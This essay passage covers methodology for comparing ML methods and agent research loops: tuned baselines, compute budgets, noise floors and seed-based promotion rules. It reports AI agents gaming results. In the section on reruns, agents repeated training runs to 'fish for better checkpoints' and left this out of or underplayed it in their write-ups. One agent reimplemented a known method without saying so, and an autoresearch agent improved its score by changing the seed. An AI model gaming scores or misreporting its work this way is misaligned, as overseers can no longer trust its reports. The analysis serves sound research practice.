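In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found a similar pattern in real training runs. Xin tested a change to Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately. The change affects weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. When both versions used the same settings, the changed version scored 0.035 bits per byte better, and the original would have needed 1.52 times as much computation to match it. When each version was tuned separately, the gap was 0.0026 bits per byte, or 1.03 times the computation.

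About 90% of the advantage came from tuning, but the rest seems to be real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0018 to 0.0034. The share that remained after tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as the models grew eightfold, although the largest used only 15 million weights at a time.

Papers on new optimizers commonly reported training language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. To check these claims, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, tried a full range of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. For larger models, they tuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for the largest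 they predicted those values from the smaller models.

To measure a speedup, the team worked out how much data AdamW would need to reach the loss the other optimizer had reached:

speedup = data AdamW needs ÷ data the other optimizer used

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten standard benchmarks, and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98%. Much of the claimed advantage had come from weak baselines. Tuning only the learning rate in a recipe that several of the earlier papers had copied made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

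Small tuning errors can produce large apparent speedups because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −α, then for small changes:

relative change in computation ≈ relative change in loss ÷ α

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a poorly tuned baseline whose loss is 2% too high would make a rival look about 40% more efficient.

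Qiu and colleagues also dispute the finding that the advantage shrinks with model size. They tuned each optimizer on a small model, then adjusted its settings for larger models using rules suited to that optimizer. Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When the team adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, the new method was badly tuned instead of the baseline, and Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

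Wen and colleagues may have disadvantaged Muon in this way. They tested their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion weights, but describe doing so only for AdamW. The studies also used different batch sizes and training lengths, so they don't settle how much of Muon's advantage survives in large models, though they agree that 2 times was too high.

Batch size can even change how optimizers rank. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) placed the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars ahead of Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The benchmark's most carefully tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

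### Equal steps, equal data or equal time

After tuning both arms of a comparison, researchers still have to decide how long to train each one. They can give both the same number of steps (weight updates), the same amount of data, or the same training time. The choice matters when one method makes more progress per step but takes longer for each step, as Muon does.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models. Muon won every main comparison when both were given equal data. When both were given equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language. In the version tested, Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time.

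A speedup measured in data translates into time as follows:

time speedup = data speedup ÷ relative time per token

According to Wen and colleagues, a good implementation can keep the extra time per step below 10%. At 10%, a data speedup of 1.4 becomes a time speedup of 1.27, and a data speedup of 1.1 disappears. If each step took twice as long, the 1.4 would become 0.7, making the new optimizer slower than the baseline.

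*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found this reversal in image generators of 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes. The choice between comparing by steps and by time doesn't always matter so much. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) ranked training methods from the AlgoPerf competition both ways, and none of the top 12 moved by more than one place.

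Which budget to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who pays for GPUs by the hour needs to know which method is faster, and someone with little training text needs to know which learns most from it. Counting steps can show that an algorithm is promising before anyone has written an efficient version. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, therefore sets separate tasks for reducing training time and the number of steps. Both tasks require the same model quality, below 1.05 bits per byte, and limit the model's size, memory and data.

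The number of tuning attempts is a budget too. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* estimated that a single randomly chosen configuration would fall short of the best one by an expected 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. A researcher who can try only one configuration may therefore prefer AdamW even if well-tuned Muon is better.

Timing comparisons also require equal conditions. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares the speed of a new training program with that of an existing one. An unrelated job was using the same machine during part of the existing program's run, and when that job ended, the program's time per step fell from 2.74 to 2.36 seconds. A five-minute run would complete 109 steps at the slower speed and 127 at the faster one, a difference that could easily decide a comparison in a loop like autoresearch. The developers discarded these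 timings and alternated the two programs on an otherwise idle machine, where the new program was about 2.6% faster.

The length of the budget can matter as much as its type. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, so they recommend comparing only finished runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review, recommends that anyone claiming a speedup specify the target loss and the stretch of training the claim is based on.

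### Reasoning methods and their weak baselines

Researchers had found weak baselines in several fields before. In 2018, they found that well-tuned older language models beat newer designs, and that most GANs (image generators that train two networks against each other) reached similar scores given enough tuning. In 2020, researchers compared methods for metric learning, which trains models to judge similarity, under equal conditions and found that years of reported progress had been small.

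The reinforcement learning methods that raise math scores went through a similar reassessment. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) that papers had tested their models with different software, temperatures, answer lengths and numbers of attempts. Changing the temperature alone could move a model's score by up to 15 percentage points, and running the same test on different hardware could move it by up to 8. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

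The team retested the models with the same software and hardware. It chose the best temperature for each model, treating temperature as a nuisance setting in Google's sense. It used ten seeds for the smallest tests and three for the others. The following models all started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, a version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | AIME'24 (average ± standard deviation) | MATH-500 |
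|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 84.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in those models, but they did confirm DeepScaleR's gains.

Methods that started from a less thoroughly trained model did better. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, scored 82.9%. The gain over the untuned model is real, but showing that Oat-Zero is the best way to train it would also require beating Alibaba's version.

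Chandak and colleagues looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most had understated the starting model's score. For example, Shao and colleagues reported 49.4% on MATH-500 for a starting model that scored 64.3% in a better, standardized test. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was also below the starting model's score in the better test. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the understated scores came from unsuitable prompts, temperatures and limits on answer length, and from programs that failed to recognize correct answers.

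This analysis has its own mismatch, because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, most of which they could not obtain. In Shao's study, training on random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, to 70.8%. If the trained model would also score 70.8% in the better test, the gain shrinks to 6.5 points. If the better test would raise both scores equally, the gain remains 21.4 points. The criticism is strong evidence that the baselines were low but weaker evidence about how much training helped. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers, which would settle such questions.

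Comparisons between agents are even harder to match, because their scores also depend on the scaffold. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests by Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Published reports often omit the details readers would need to detect such effects. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment. Only one person scored the papers, but these omissions are easy to check.

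### A bug in only one arm

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a weak baseline to faulty software. The usual way to train a reasoning model is to have it imitate worked solutions first and then apply reinforcement learning. Several papers claimed better results from mixing the two stages. Their baselines used training software that split each batch into smaller pieces to save memory, but because of a bug, only the first piece affected the weights. The mixed methods used different software without this bug.

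After repairs, the usual method averaged 57.0% on six math tests, compared with 53.2% for the best published mixed method. With a Llama model, the scores on a smaller set of tests were 43.7% and 21.5%. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the team reran its own baselines but took most scores for the mixed methods from their papers. It reran two of the mixed methods, and both scored below their published results. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method, SRFT, scored higher than the usual method, at 62.5% to 59.9%.

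A poorly tuned baseline had also inflated SRFT's lead. SRFT's developers had trained their imitation baseline with a tenth of the learning rate that Limozin and colleagues used, and with twice the batch size. Better settings raised that baseline from 48.3% to 53.8% and cut SRFT's lead over it from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### Changing one thing at a time

The baseline's software had a second bug, which gave some training examples too much weight when their lengths differed. To separate the two effects, Limozin and colleagues trained the imitation baseline with neither bug fixed, with each fixed alone, and with both fixed:

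| | Weighting bug present | Weighting bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Dropped-data bug present** | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| **Dropped-data bug fixed** | 53.4 | 54.0 |

Fixing the weighting bug alone added 0.8 points, and fixing the dropped-data bug alone added 5.1. Changing one factor at a time lets researchers attribute each gain to a cause. If the team had only compared 48.3 with 54.0, they could not have told which fix mattered.

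The table can also reveal an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one change depends on another:

interaction = both changes − first change only − second change only + neither

The interaction between the two repairs is 54.0 − 53.4 − 49.1 + 48.3 = −0.2 points, well within the variation between seeds, so their effects are nearly independent.

Other changes depend heavily on each other. Suppose a baseline scores 1.000 bits per byte, a larger batch alone worsens this to 1.006, a higher learning rate alone worsens it to 1.004, and the two together improve it to 0.990. A loop that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements would reject both. An agent that suspects an interaction should also test the two changes together.

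Interactions also complicate ablations, in which a researcher removes one part of a finished method to see what it contributes. Suppose two changes fix the same problem, so either one lowers the score from 1.000 to 0.990 and both together lower it to 0.989. Removing either change from the finished method worsens the score by only 0.001, which makes both look useless, even though removing both worsens it by 0.011.

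Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Karpathy's 20 changes have about a million combinations (2²⁰), and testing them all at five minutes each on one GPU would take ten years. Removing one change at a time, plus one run with all 20, takes 21 runs and less than two hours. This would miss some interactions but find most changes that do nothing or make results worse, provided their effects are larger than the variation between seeds.

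### Pairing the arms and testing the comparison

Pairing makes small differences easier to see. If both arms start from the same random weights and read the training text in the same order, a lucky start can help both and cancel out of the difference. When each arm's scores have a standard deviation of *s* and the correlation between the paired scores is *r*, the difference has this standard deviation:

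standard deviation of difference = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*))

Suppose the results in each of two arms of an experiment have standard deviation *s* across seeds. The difference between a run in one arm and a run in the other has standard deviation 1.41*s* if their results are uncorrelated, and 0.45*s* if pairing runs by seed gives a correlation of 0.9. Without pairing, a researcher would need about ten times as many runs to get the same precision. The benefit depends on how similar the arms are, since the same seed may produce unrelated starting weights if a change alters the model's structure.

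In Xin's study, the changed version of Muon won with all four paired seeds at the smallest size. If neither version were better, the changed one would win all four with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. This calculation counts only wins, but how large the differences were is also informative.

Test questions can be paired as well. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and one gets 410 right and the other 400. If the researcher treats these as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points and means little. But suppose the models differ on only 30 questions, with the first right on 20 and the second right on the other 10. Comparing them question by question then reduces the standard error to about 1.1 points. The first model's lead is still uncertain, but it is large enough to justify a larger test.

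Even a carefully paired comparison may unfairly favor one arm. A researcher can check for this by running the baseline against itself, as in an A/A test, with all the tuning, scoring and selection of the real experiment. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the experiment reports the best of 30 runs for the "new" arm but a single run for the baseline. The baseline will then appear to beat itself by about 0.004 on average.

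One such test isn't enough, because changing the random seed alone can produce a difference of that size. Repeating the test nine times reduces the uncertainty in the average to 0.001 or less, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.004 but not one of 0.001.

Limozin and colleagues ran this kind of test by training the same imitation baseline with both sets of software. It scored 48.3% with the software used for the published baselines and 53.8% with the software used for the new methods, so the software alone gave the new methods a 5.5-point advantage. After the repairs, the scores were 54.0% and 53.8%.

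A baseline compared with itself can tie even if its learning rate is wrong, because the poor setting lowers both scores equally. The setting becomes a problem only when a different method replaces the baseline in one arm of the comparison.

### Agents against human researchers

Claims about automated research also need matched comparisons. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents could train small language models to avoid failures such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each of ten such failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, saw the methods' scores, and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the best methods also improved on the untrained model in a held-out test.

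For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea, trained the model with three seeds, and scored it on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each failure | About 150 scored methods | About four ideas on average |
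| Feedback | Scores after each attempt | None |
| Working time | Five agents, up to 48 hours each | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Cost for each failure at the study's hourly rates | Up to $960 for model use | Up to $1,200 per idea, or about $5,100 in all |

At these rates, the human ideas could cost more than five times as much per failure as the agents' model use. But the agents had far more attempts, and only they received feedback. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison because the humans could not revise their ideas. They also note that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and that their paid participants may not represent the strongest researchers.

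The scoring made the lack of feedback more costly. For each benchmark, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark, 50% on another and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 37%. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. An agent could see a zero score and fix the method in its next attempt, but a human idea that needed one correction stayed at zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero.

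Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several searches, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Comparing the agents' best method with the best human proposal is fairer, and the summary reports that the agents' method is only 20% ahead on that comparison.

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, or about 20 attempts if they worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours. So the study shows that a team of agents with feedback can soon outperform a few untested human proposals. The researchers could compare the quality of ideas by scoring each agent's first proposal against the human ones. Comparing research ability would require letting people run experiments and revise their methods too.

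The study's ablations used the same agents with one resource removed. Without the shared forum, the share of the gap closed on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature review it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues call these results only suggestive, because each condition was run only once. The two starting figures also differ by 6.1 points, about as much as the forum's apparent effect.

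A better-matched experiment tested whether human ideas are useful starting points. The team ran 30 searches in which the agents began with a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, with the same failures, models and literature review. The two groups performed about equally well. Both had access to human research through the literature, so the result concerns only who sets the initial direction. The guided agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try. In another test, on harmful requests, five agents that each started from a different human idea explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods their approaches were no more varied than those of the other teams.

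## Telling a real improvement from a lucky run

The last improvement on the chart that Karpathy published with autoresearch is labeled "random seed 42 -> 137", as a commenter named categoricalrift pointed out on Hacker News in March 2026. The agent had edited the seed, not improved the method. Training happened to end at a lower score, and the loop kept the edit because its only test is whether the score went down. After a later overnight session, Karpathy noted that seed 137 did not help there and that an earlier gain from a 5% warm-up did not reproduce either.

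This case is easy to recognize because the seed appears in the label, but other changes can also win by luck. A slightly different learning rate also sends training down a different path, so its score includes a new random draw. Moving the seed to a file the agent can't edit stops it from choosing seeds, but chance still affects the score of every new version of the code.

### Measuring the noise floor

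The noise floor is how much the metric varies between runs that differ only in their seed. A researcher can measure it in three steps:

1. Freeze the baseline's code, settings and data.
2. Run it with *K* seeds chosen in advance.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the *K* scores.

σ = √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − average)² ÷ (*K* − 1)]

Suppose five runs of the old optimizer score 0.998, 1.001, 0.999, 1.003 and 0.999 bits per byte. The average is 1.000 and the standard deviation is 0.002. The new optimizer's score of 0.980 is ten standard deviations better, which is too large a difference to be luck.

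Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, a measured σ of 0.002 is compatible with a true value from 0.0012 to 0.0057. Ten runs narrow the range to 0.0014 to 0.0037, and in autoresearch they take 50 minutes.

The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score reflects only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives it as ±3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 questions. When the researchers retrained the same model with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large. Until then, they had been comparing training recipes as if each recipe would score the same every time.

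The measured noise also depends on what the seed controls. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra models to test whether a set of improvements, the best of them about 2%, stood out from the noise. Different starting weights changed the results a good deal, while randomness later in training had little effect. Keeping the starting weights fixed would have made the noise look much too low.

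Some users of autoresearch have added their own noise estimates. In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon describes a program that marks each result as keep, discard or retest. It estimates noise from the spread of the last five experiments, because a single baseline run was too noisy to serve as a reference. This needs no extra runs, but those experiments contain different changes, so their spread mixes real effects with luck, a problem that repeating unchanged code avoids.

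Agents that measure noise themselves seem to do better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 long runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The instructions included a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. This doesn't prove that the measurement caused the better results, because stronger models may be more likely both to measure noise and to do well.

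### The best of many worthless changes

Suppose an agent tries *N* changes that have no effect at all. Each score is then a random draw around the baseline's true average, and the best one will probably look like an improvement. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of them is expected to lie this many standard deviations from the average:

κ(*N*) = *N* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The last factor is the chance that all the other draws are worse.

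| Worthless changes tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if σ is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.006 |

Going from 100 changes to 1,000 raises the expected best result by only about 0.7 standard deviations. Lowering the noise is therefore more effective than shortening the search. Averaging four runs per change halves σ, which lowers the expected best of 1,000 to 0.003.

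A related calculation gives the number of worthless changes that a loop like autoresearch will keep. The first change beats the baseline's score half the time. The second sets a new record only if it is the best of three scores, which has a chance of one third, and so on:

expected number kept = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

This holds for any amount of noise, and the noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve. For 83 worthless changes, the sum is about 4. Karpathy's agent kept 15 of 83, so luck alone is a poor explanation for that session, though it could account for several of the 15. For 700 worthless changes, the sum is about 6. Sharon had six "improvements" after 700 experiments and was reasonable to have no confidence in any of them.

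### Agents that reran training to get better scores

Agents can also exploit this effect knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that its model has never seen. The recent paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

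Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to each invent a method for further training a language model and beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide when to stop.

When both agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances at a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model from some point in training. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some metrics. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. (Agents in Anthropic's research have picked favorable seeds too.)

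Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, which reduced the figure to 15%. They give one figure for both corrections, so it's unclear how much of the lost gain was luck. Even the 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

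The bias grows with the number of reruns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two equivalent runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. A reader who knows the number of reruns can roughly correct for this, but Sol's readers had no reason to suspect that a correction was needed. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear how little those methods contributed.

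Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. They think it was likely reward hacking, which is raising the score in ways that don't serve its purpose. Whichever it was, a reader judging whether the improvement is real has to discount the reruns.

Models released after Epoch built the task had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the task no longer cleanly tested whether they could invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but didn't mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor experiments. Fable 5 scored below the published method even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. These results all concern one paper, so they are better evidence that agents sometimes fish for lucky runs than of how often they do.

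### A second seed for small gains

The simplest defense is to require a larger gain, or to repeat the run when the gain is small. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, do both. In their system, a team of agents shares a log of all experiments and a champion, the best program found so far. The promotion rule works like this:

1. Run the changed program once and compute its gain over the champion.
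2. If the gain is larger than the measured noise band, make the changed program the champion.
3. If the gain is positive but within the band, run the program again with a second seed, and promote it only if the second run confirms the gain.
4. Otherwise, keep the old champion.

Suppose the band is twice the noise floor, or 2σ. If a worthless change and the champion each have one fresh run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2σ, as for any two independent runs. A gain of 2σ is therefore only 2 ÷ √2 = 1.41 standard deviations of the difference, and the chance of exceeding it is

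1 − Φ(1.41) ≈ 8%

So about one worthless change in 13 passes immediately, not the one in 44 that "two standard deviations" might suggest.

The second seed adds more false winners than the first step. Another 42% of worthless changes show a gain between zero and 2σ. If the second run only has to beat the champion's recorded score, the loop promotes about 34% of all worthless changes in total, compared with 50% if it accepted any gain. Much of the problem is that both runs are compared with the same champion score, so if that score was unlucky, both will probably beat it. Rerunning the champion as well, and requiring the average gain to exceed a threshold, would be considerably stricter.

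These figures change a great deal when the champion's score was itself lucky. Suppose the champion won as the best of 100 worthless changes, so its recorded score is 2.5σ too good. A new worthless change now has to be 4.5σ lucky to pass at once. But real improvements have to overcome the same 2.5σ:

| | Champion's score from one fresh run | Champion's score 2.5σ too good |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless change passes at once | 8% | under 0.001% |
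| Worthless change passes at once or after a second run | 34% | under 0.01% |
| Change with a real gain of 3σ passes at once | 76% | 7% |
| Change with a real gain of 3σ passes at once or after a second run | 97% | 50% |

If the champion's score came from a lucky run it could not repeat, an agent may see a long row of failures and wrongly conclude that it has run out of good ideas. Rerunning the champion with fresh seeds and using the new average as the score to beat fixes this.

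*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls the effect lock-in and looks for it in loops where small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. Each loop scored its rewrites on 16 to 256 questions, and Hu and Tang measured the true effects on 600 others. Here the luck comes from the choice of questions instead of the training seed. With 16 questions, the measured gain of a rewrite that replaced an earlier winner was 5.2 points too high on average, whereas a comparison on fresh questions should have made it 9.7 points too high. Lock-in would produce this smaller overstatement, because an earlier winner with a lucky score makes every later gain look smaller. Hu and Tang could not establish whether lock-in also made the loops miss real improvements.

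Gao and colleagues report another possible case of lock-in. When autoresearch continued from a champion that their own system had found, it accepted none of 100 changes. If the changes had no effect and the champion's score came from an ordinary single run, the chance of accepting none would be 1 in 101. Either the recorded score was lucky or most of the changes were harmful. The score could be beaten, since AutoScientists made seven accepted improvements from a champion where autoresearch made none.

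### When a false winner becomes the baseline

Changes with no effect mostly waste time and clutter the code. Harmful changes that happen to get a good score do more damage, because the loop builds on them.

Suppose every change makes the score worse by 0.001, half the noise floor σ, and the loop reruns both the champion and the changed program before each decision. If it accepts any gain, about 36% of the changes pass. After 100 changes, the true score has worsened by about 36 × 0.001 = 0.036, from 1.000 to 1.036. The accepted changes showed an average gain of about 0.0019, so the gains in the log add up to about 0.070. Requiring a gain of 2σ would cut the number of harmful changes accepted to about four and the total worsening to about 0.004.

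A champion's lucky record score blocks harmful changes as well as real improvements. If the loop reruns the champion and replaces that record with a fair score, it needs a higher threshold for accepting changes to keep harmful ones out.

The right threshold depends on the ideas. Hu and Tang show that, if true effects follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation *s*, and the measured differences have independent errors with standard deviation *e*, a change is worth keeping when its measured gain exceeds

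threshold = −μ × *e*² ÷ *s*²

If ideas make the score worse by 0.001 on average, with *s* at 0.002 and *e* at 0.0028 (√2 × 0.002), the threshold is about 0.002. If the ideas differ less from each other, with *s* at 0.001, the threshold rises to about 0.008. A large measured gain is then more likely to be luck, because few of the ideas could have produced it.

Hu and Tang's ideas were mostly bad. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they replaced. But the steady decline in the example is a worst case. In an early set of runs, loops with 16 questions had seemed to get worse on one task. In a larger study that the team planned in advance, four of eight such loops ended below their starting point, and the average loss was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, the score the loops used to select rewrites rose by 12.5 points,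 so the main harm was that the loops reported gains that weren't real.

Retesting previously accepted changes can catch some that only appeared to help. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the stronger models repeated their ablations after each new combination of changes and removed parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new change made them useless. The stronger models also retested rejected ideas when the recipe changed, since changes can interact.

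### Fresh seeds before a result counts

A different approach is to let the loop search freely and hold back belief until a separate test. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, describe a framework in which an agent tunes programs that steer spacecraft. It has this reseeding rule:

1. Run a fixed baseline with ten seeds to find its average and σ.
2. Let the agent search, with one run per configuration.
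3. Rerun the top few configurations with fresh seeds that played no part in the search.
4. Accept a configuration only if its new average beats the baseline's by at least 2σ, and every run meets the safety requirements.

This test also uses a 2σ margin, but it is far stricter than looking for a 2σ gain between single runs. With ten runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.45σ, so a configuration no better than the baseline would pass only if the difference were about 4.5 standard deviations above zero by chance. The probability of that is a little under one in a thousand, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating σ from ten runs.

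In the first task, a spacecraft had to reach a target point. The baseline missed it by 4.04 meters on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The agent's best single run missed by 0.094 meters. After reseeding, a smaller network proved more reliable than the one that produced that run, and the smaller network's average of 0.101 meters became the official result. The second task was to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The network with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds, and a wider network that averaged 0.38 replaced it. Reseeding changed the winner in both tasks, although the total improvement in each was far too large to be luck.

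The first task also shows why one noise floor may not suit a whole search. The final configuration's error varied by only 0.007 meters between seeds, 37 times less than the baseline's. Jain and Linares still used the baseline's σ to judge the agent's edits, and treated an edit as irrelevant if removing it changed the error by less than half of σ, or 0.13 meters. Removing an edit could therefore more than double the final error and count as no effect. Four edits seemed irrelevant on this test, but removing all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so the framework kept them. Measuring σ again at the new best configuration would have given a finer test.

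The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind Prime Intellect's experiment, uses a fixed target instead of a baseline. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. For the agents, Prime Intellect used a rule close to the contest's own:

1. Run the recipe on eight fixed seeds that the agent can't change.
2. Average the eight final losses.
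3. Accept the record only if the average is below 3.27859.

With a margin of 0.00141, a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 passes about once in a thousand attempts. This implies a noise floor of about 0.0013, since the average of eight runs varies by 0.0013 ÷ √8 = 0.00046, and the margin is 3.1 times that. The baseline recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test, while the contest accepted it at 3,250.

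With a fixed target, a record set by luck doesn't make the target harder for later attempts. The rule also stops agents from adding runs until the average looks good, which some had done in earlier experiments. But an agent can still pass by luck if it makes enough attempts. If it submits 100 slightly different recipes that each have a true average loss of 3.28, each has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

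| | AutoScientists | Spacecraft framework | NanoGPT speedrun with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Current champion | Baseline's average over ten seeds | Fixed loss of 3.28 |
| Fresh runs | One more if the gain is small | Ten for each of the leading candidates | Eight for each record claim |
| Chance that a worthless change passes one test | About 8% at once with a 2σ band | Just under 0.1% | About 0.1% for a recipe exactly at the target |
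| Main weakness | Depends on luck in the champion's score | Certifies the total gain, not each step | Repeated attempts |

The same caution applies to Prime Intellect's ranking of models. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so each model's result partly reflects that selection. Two runs of the same model with the same software were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Claude Fable 5's record of 2,726 steps beats Claude Opus 5's 2,920 by much more than that, but the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is very weak evidence that either model is better.

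### When more seeds are worth the time

Repeating every experiment would make most searches much smaller for the same compute. An earlier speedrun by Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 processors. Repeating each run with eight seeds would have taken about 112,000 hours in total.

Most ideas don't deserve eight runs, and a cheap first test can remove many of them. Suppose an agent has 400 ideas, of which 20 bring a real gain of 2σ and the rest do nothing, and it already knows the baseline's average precisely. Any idea that beats this average by more than 1σ passes:

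| Procedure | Total runs | Real gains accepted, out of 20 | Worthless changes accepted, out of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run for each idea | 400 | 17 | 60 |
| Eight runs for each idea | 3,200 | 20 | 1 |
| One run for each idea, then eight fresh runs for those that pass | about 1,020 | 17 | 0 |

Screening followed by confirmation misses three real gains but needs less than a third of the runs. Using all 3,200 runs this way, a researcher could test about 1,260 ideas of the same quality and find 53 real gains instead of 20. The confirmation has to use only the fresh runs, because luck inflates the scores that get ideas through screening.

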